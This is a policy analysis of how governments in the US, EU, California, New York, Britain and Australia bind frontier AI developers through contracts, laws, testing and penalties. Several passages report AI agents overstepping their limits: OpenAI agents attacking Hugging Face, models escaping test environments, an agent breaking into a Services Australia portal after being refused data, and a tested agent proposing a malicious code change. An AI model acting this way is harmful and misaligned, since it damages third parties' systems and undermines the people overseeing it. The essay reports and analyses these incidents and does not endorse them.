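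Anthropic's refusal was less disruptive than it could have been, because Amodei offered to help with the transition. Trump had threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. Withdrawing immediately might not have achieved much anyway, because copies of Claude already on military systems would have kept running. The military would have felt the loss when it needed a newer version. A supplier's power to hurt a government by leaving therefore depends partly on how fast models improve. If last year's model is still good enough, the government can take its time finding a replacement.

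A refusal matters more when no other model comes close, because D is then large and may stay so for years. Cotra estimates that the leading developers are only months apart, which suggests that the leading models generally had close rivals in 2026, though Mythos may have been an exception.

If every capable developer refused, the government would have to train its own model, compel a company to help or give up the use it had in mind. That did not happen in 2026. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while their employers took on more military work. Developers would also struggle to organise a joint refusal, because an agreement among competitors not to sell to a customer could break antitrust law. Each would have to decide separately to refuse.

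The September ruling makes that less likely. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint for the technology industry. CCIA's concern is unsurprising because it had backed Anthropic in court, but a small developer with one big government customer has good reason to share it. A company may also fear trouble from other agencies. When the Commerce Department issued its export-control order in June, Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute.

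### Can a supplier's terms make a government's promise believable?

The department insisted that it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. Citizens might still wonder what would stop a future president from using AI to watch them. Officials could change their policy with an internal memo if the government owned the model, but if a supplier's contract forbids mass surveillance, they have to persuade, deceive or replace the supplier.

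Anthropic's clauses were a weak version of this. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. Asking about a use was also risky. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Although Anthropic later assured the department that it had no objection to that use, Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. The clauses also protected only Americans from mass surveillance, so they gave Canadians or Germans no assurance against it.

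The clauses made the change of policy public. To remove two sentences from a contract, the department had to issue an ultimatum, change suppliers and defend itself in two courts. Voters who care about surveillance now know that the government insisted on removing the limit. The clauses had tied officials' hands in Fearon's sense, but the consequences of dropping the limit were not serious enough to deter them.

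Hegseth replied that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

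This is a strong argument about who should make the final decision. Voters can remove a president or a senator but not Amodei. A different executive might refuse to let the military defend an ally, or might drop the limits on surveillance to win a contract. Legislation would bind every supplier, and courts could enforce it long after a contract expired.

Until such a law exists, the argument is a weaker reason to forbid suppliers from setting terms. "All lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Voters also cannot punish officials for a secret programme. A supplier that refuses openly leaves the decision with elected leaders, because they can buy from someone else, as they did here. Secretly disabling a model during a war would take the decision away from them, but Lin found no reasonable basis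 for suspecting Anthropic of planning that.

Congress could write the limit on mass surveillance into law while leaving companies free to refuse other work. Officials would then have to obey the limit even if they switched from Anthropic to OpenAI.

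## Binding laws in the European Union, California and New York

Several legislatures have written rules for frontier developers into law. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a narrower law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December. Some developers supported parts of these laws and others opposed them. Unlike the White House Accord, the laws apply even to companies that objected.

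### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of the text concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter deals with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power products like ChatGPT and Claude. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of these models have to document relevant information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

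Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which would take almost four months on a machine doing a billion billion calculations a second. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any serious risks, such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

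These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the powers the Commission's AI Office now has. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a developer to correct problems, impose fines, and make a developer take a model off the EU market.

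On paper, the EU can legally require developers to provide both the information and the engineering work it needs. But the duties are broad. For example, a developer must provide "adequate" cybersecurity, and somebody has to decide what is adequate for a model that can find software flaws faster than the people protecting it can.

### How much a fine would deter

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, that comes to $1.5 billion.

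That equals the penalty in the earlier example, in which a developer gains $500 million by skipping a required test. If the developer has no reputation to lose, the fine deters it only when p × e is at least one third.

The deterrent may be much weaker in practice because the Act bases the maximum fine on turnover from the preceding financial year, which helps companies that are growing quickly. If the developer had earned only $17 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be $510 million, which would deter it only if it were almost certain of being punished.

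Regulators also tend to stay well below the maximum fine. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1 percent of Meta's turnover, and the law allowed 4 percent. If the AI Office also imposed about a quarter of its maximum, the developer with $50 billion in turnover would pay $375 million, which is less than it gained by skipping the test.

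Losing the European market would hurt the developer more. If it made a fifth of its sales in the EU, it would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue over three months. But European hospitals and companies that relied on the model would lose it too, so the Commission would face the flood-plain problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and officials may find it harder to order a recall than to threaten one.

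### A code that developers could refuse to sign

Because the Act's duties are general, it provided for a Code of Practice to spell them out, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people and organisations contributed. Developers had dedicated workshops with the experts, which gave them more say than most other participants, but they did not control the text.

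The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They have to write a framework for managing severe risks and report to the AI Office on how they applied it to each new model. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable but has to justify its decision.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though Google complained that the AI Act and the Code might slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond what the Act required. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected particularly to the Code's copyright rules.

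These refusals had fairly modest effects. If the strong claim were right, they should have left a gap in the EU's rules. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must still comply and find their own way to prove it. Mätzler confirms in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to meet the substance of the three chapters by other means. The Commission had also warned companies outside the Code to expect more questions. Meta's refusal therefore gave it more freedom over how to comply, and probably more paperwork.

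Still, the Code shows how much a regulator values willing companies. Because most leading developers signed it, the AI Office can compare their reports and ask why one company's safeguards are weaker than another's. If all had refused, the office would have had to work out case by case what the Act required, probably in court.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it has ended. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models.

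It urgently needed to investigate the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

By September the Commission had taken a tougher tone. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

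OpenAI and Anthropic had each given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

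On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined either company or restricted a model.

The EU's procedure is slower than the American export-control order, which took two models offline in an evening. But it is easier to rely on, because the duties are public and a company can challenge a fine in court. The policy also does not depend on one minister's letter, so one government could not suddenly end it by changing its mind.

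It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. That argument seems stronger if a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe than if the model was purely experimental. If the lawyers who doubt that argument are right, F is zero for some of the most alarming things AI systems did in 2026, however large the maximum fine.

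The AI Office also has few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its model-evaluation unit at 36, and they have to follow every leading developer in the world. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check, for instance, how much compute a company really used and whether its test results are accurate. Until it can, p will depend heavily on how candid developers are.

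### What the "digital omnibus" delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part on AI postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay. American technology companies and the Trump administration had also criticised the EU's rules. But the Commission also had a practical reason to agree, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Most member states were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their point of contact for enforcement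 would be, a step due the previous August, according to 高.

The European companies had wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well, but it did not, and the AI Office's powers over frontier developers started on the original date. The omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Companies evidently had a lot of influence over the timetable, but they did not choose which rules survived.

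### From a vetoed bill to SB 53 in California

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models came closest to supporting the strong claim. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

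OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, won several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law based on the size and cost of a model could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Three of the most powerful companies in the state got the outcome they wanted when Newsom rejected the bill, which is some evidence of a corporate veto. However, some academics and leading Democrats also opposed the bill, and Newsom held the power to reject it. He also asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative, and a year later he signed one.

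California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

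SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the AI Act may not cover. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. But they have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count as a critical incident under that provision.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. This makes a voluntary commitment binding, which addresses the problem that Wang and colleagues found with the White House pledges. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can relax it later, provided that it publishes and explains the change.

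Company positions shaped SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final text includes a small part of what OpenAI wanted, since it lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. Legislators also removed an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. SB 53 does not require developers to keep a dangerous model off the market.

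SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than the EU's, at most $1 million per violation. A developer that stood to gain $500 million from a violation would not be deterred even if it were certain to pay the fine, so the law has to work mainly through reputation, whistleblowers and the evidence it creates for other lawsuits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original text would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

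Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025. The revised law closely follows SB 53. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties by 90 percent. But legislators kept an incident-reporting deadline shorter than California's, and the law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

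| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
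| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### California takes OpenAI to court

The summer's break-ins also tested how well a state can get information from an unwilling company. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI.

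The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

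Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company responded with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of messages. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some of the material.

Even so, the dispute shows why compliance can be a poor substitute for willing help. A state can order a company to hand over its records, but the company's lawyers will read the order as narrowly as they can, and officials may not know which records to ask for. Bonta responded by going to court, where a judge can order more disclosure, but a developer may have replaced the model in question before the judge rules.

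### Attempts in Washington to override the states

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress for a federal law that overrides them, which is known as pre-emption. Several leading developers and investors have lobbied for pre-emption, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down.

Attempts to block state AI laws failed repeatedly in 2025. The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing them into a budget bill, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states. But a president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, and six months later ABC News' *Trump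 tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

The 2026 proposals offered more in return for pre-empting state laws. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the targeted laws as those related to AI development, which fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act well. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September went further by pairing pre-emption with a federal power to block unsafe models, but talks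 on it stalled.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard. California can keep a governor's promise to regulate AI even if every developer in the state objects, but it cannot stop Congress from overriding the law.

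### Influence without a veto

Developers had considerable influence over what these laws say, but did not stop them from passing. California dropped the audits from SB 53, New York reduced its penalties, and neither state ended up with the power to hold back a dangerous model.

The evidence that companies lack a veto is strongest in Europe. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against binding rules. The final Act still contained binding duties, even though three of the EU's largest governments had sided with their own AI companies. Meta later refused to sign the Code of Practice but remained subject to those duties.

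The American laws are weaker evidence. By the time SB 53 passed, the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and Anthropic supported the law. Requiring companies to do roughly what they already do doesn't show that a legislature could make them do something burdensome. SB 1047 would have been a better test, but it never became law. Still, a company that is legally required to follow its framework can no longer quietly drop it when a competitor gets ahead.

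Companies can also threaten to keep their products out of a place whose laws they dislike. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta went further in 2024 and withheld a new model from the EU. It cited the unpredictability of European regulation, though its main difficulty was with data protection law.

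Leaving the EU altogether would usually cost a developer more than the fine it avoided. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, would give up $10 billion a year to avoid a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Holding back one product for a few months costs far less, so it is a more believable threat. How much it worries a government depends on what else its citizens can use. When Meta kept its model out of Europe, Europeans could turn to OpenAI, Google or Mistral. If the missing product were the only one that could find and fix a certain kind of software flaw, European officials would find it much harder to enforce the rules against its developer. The EU spent much of 2026 asking for access to such a model.

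## Britain and Australia, which depend on American developers

Britain and Australia have smaller markets to bargain with than the EU, and in 2026 neither had a law written for frontier models. Most of the leading models their citizens and agencies use come from American companies. A British or Australian leader may therefore need help from those companies, the US government, or both to make credible commitments on AI governance.

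Britain and Australia need the agreement of both the developer and the US government to get early access to a new American model. When the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June, Anthropic's willingness to cooperate could not help the British officials who were testing them. OpenAI does not need permission, however, to tell the Australian government if it finds that its agent has broken into an Australian website.

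Suppose a British official sees a 90 percent chance that an American developer will keep its promise to supply a model next year, and an 80 percent chance that the US government will allow it to. If the two risks are independent, Britain has a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, chance of getting a model. Adding a second, equally reliable American developer raises this only to 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79 percent, and no number of American suppliers can raise it above 80 percent.

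### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, attended its session on testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The government announced afterwards that governments would have "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs".

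That modest promise doesn't specify which models a company must hand over, or how long before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test a model before releasing it.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework, to define what risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. They would share information too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their "respective home governments", which for OpenAI and Anthropic means the US government. Britain co-hosted the summit, but the commitments gave it no particular right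 to American developers' information.

### What the AI Security Institute has tested

Britain's access to unreleased models improved after the Seoul summit. In late 2024 its AI Safety Institute and the American counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that year. The memoranda are statements of intent and are not legally enforceable.

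In 2025 OpenAI said Britain's institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI's engineers then worked on. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the institute as voluntary. Developers had a reason to volunteer, since skilled attackers were testing their systems for free.

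In April 2026 the institute received Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute had estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a tester who loses access for half a year has results only for models that manage tasks less than half as long as current models can.

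Testing also gives a government information that has not gone through the developer first. In the summer of 2026, an agent that the AI Security Institute was testing proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. The institute says its staff stopped every test within an hour of the alert. They reviewed 122 runs, most of them with Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 problem cases in 10 of them. The incident was embarrassing for a safety body, but British officials learned first-hand how the models behave when a test environment fails to contain them.

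*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September, after the White House asked for American tests to come first, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The refusal reportedly caused concern in Whitehall. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed an Anthropic model, though Anthropic apparently released its March 2024 models without the institute's tests too. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before.

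Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, thinks that any British AI strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The test of Astra suggests that this is too bleak for now. But McBride is right that Washington is the weak point, because the AI Security Institute's skills give developers a reason to return for more tests but give Washington much less reason to cooperate.

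### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It published a six-page safety report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish its safety report by then, and to name the outside bodies that had tested it.

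Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models go through rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 had done so too.

The signatories had the stronger argument about purpose, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing anything, so Google could claim to have kept a promise that 60 legislators thought it had broken, and nobody could rule on the dispute. Google's reply also left unclear whether the institute's checks came before or after the release, which a British minister would most want to know.

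### The British bill that has not arrived

Developers grant this access voluntarily. The institute is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". Ministers then repeatedly put off publishing a bill. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

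The delay was a choice, and developers could not have stopped Parliament from passing a bill. A statute could ban companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until the institute has tested it. It would have the most force against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. But it could not make Anthropic disobey an American order. If Washington refused to let the model go abroad for testing, the law would only keep it off the British market.

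### The Medicare breach

Australia learned in 2026 that a government may know little about what American models are doing to its computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal model without the usual public safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

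OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing past runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | OpenAI, or Services Australia through its own monitoring |
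| Internal record to the email | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 | The Australian government |

A law requiring companies to report breaches promptly would have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done and Services Australia had not noticed either. A badly designed law could even lengthen that stage, because if the reporting deadline depends on when a company discovers a breach, the company can avoid having to report by not looking for one.

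In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it had handled the response badly. Parliament's inquiry wanted to hear from Sam Altman. According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Altman declined, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise instead. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic's Dave Orr told the inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", but Australia could not enforce that promise.

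### What Australia could do, and what it plans

Before the breach, Australia had decided against a special law for AI safety. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (April 2026) kept established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test models and advise existing regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* puts the institute's funding at A$29.9 million (about £15 million). Britain had given an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its own institute.

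Existing law fit the incident poorly. Hacking offences generally require that a person intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in. Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution anyway. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

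On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new regulator, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would commit a crime if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. That offence would deal with the 54 days better than a reporting rule, because a company that never reviewed its agents' behaviour would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

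These are still plans. In July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton wrote in *AI in Australia's interests* that they expected to legislate the country's wider AI standards early in 2027, so as of December 2026 OpenAI's promise to report the next breach faster remains voluntary.

In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet writes that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave, and that government efforts will rely on "constructive cooperation", backed by requirements to share information. The review suggests sending officials to work inside frontier developers. It also advises the government to keep encouraging developers to set up research and training in Australia "to maximise leverage" over them. An office and a data centre give a regulator something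 to fine or inspect, but the company can threaten to take the jobs and investment elsewhere, and a government that has tried for years to attract a developer may not want to drive it out.

### Bargaining with a small market

Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* interprets Albanese's July policy as a signal that access to the Australian market will come with conditions. Australia has tried to impose conditions on technology companies before. When it was about to pass a law in 2021 making Google and Facebook pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, and Microsoft publicly offered Bing as a replacement. Facebook blocked news across the country for about a week, then restored it after the government softened the bill. The law passed and publishers got paid, although Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023,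 Meta blocked news there and was still blocking it two years later.

So a middle-sized country can impose conditions, but it should expect a company to threaten to leave to see whether it backs down. In the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, a fifth came from the EU. If Australia accounts for 2 percent and Britain for 4 percent, leaving them would cost the developer $1 billion and $2 billion a year. The developer would not give up that revenue to avoid reporting a break-in within three days, but it might if the country demanded a separate version of every model.

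The US government can also use trade to retaliate against countries that set conditions on American developers. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. An AI rule that falls mostly on American companies could prompt a similar response.

Government contracts are a gentler tool. A ministry can refuse to buy from a developer that won't promise prompt notice of incidents anywhere in the country, including those caused by models it has not put on sale. Such a promise could have covered the Medicare agent. A contract helps less against a sudden loss of access, because a developer will obey an American order before it honours a foreign contract. The Pentagon's installed copies of Claude could keep running after its quarrel with Anthropic, and an ally might ask for installed copies too. But sending a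 model's weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than answering questions over the internet does, so Washington could forbid it with a stronger legal basis.

Joint action would help with both problems. If Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea together made up 15 percent of the developer's sales, they could bargain with access to $7.5 billion in annual sales. They could also accept one another's test results, so that a developer faced one examination instead of five, which would answer the companies' most reasonable complaint. But each country would have to keep to the common rule when a developer, or Washington, offered it a better deal alone. The trusted partners scheme discussed at Évian tempts countries to take such deals, since it would let American officials approve each country separately.

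### Domestic models as insurance

A domestic model can be useful without being the best in the world. In the example at the start, two American developers gave Britain a 79 percent chance of having a good model next year. Suppose a British or French developer, whose supply does not depend on Washington, has an even chance of producing a model good enough to replace theirs. Britain's chance of having at least one usable model then rises to almost 90 percent, a far bigger gain than it got from the second American supplier.

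Building domestic AI capacity is expensive. In June 2026 the European Commission unveiled a technology sovereignty package that included plans to boost European AI, Newsday reported. That package and the extra French funding Macron promised at Évian added to InvestAI, the EU's 2025 plan to raise €200 billion. Of this, €20 billion is for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In the same month that InvestAI was launched, France announced €109 billion of AI investment, most of it private and much of it foreign. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips.

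Bitter counts hundreds of billions of dollars going to such programmes among the G7's members, but the total makes the programmes look more useful than they are. One of the examples, France's PROQCIMA, is a programme to build quantum computers, which will not find flaws in a hospital's software if Mythos becomes unavailable. The American developers are also expanding. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they meant to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, more than 20 times the EU's budget for gigafactories.

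Hosting a data centre also gives a country only limited protection. The June order applied worldwide, so a server in Sydney running Fable 5 would have had to stop. Even a European model needs chips, and the best ones come mainly from Nvidia, another American company subject to export controls. A government that already has the chips can keep using them for a few years after a ban.

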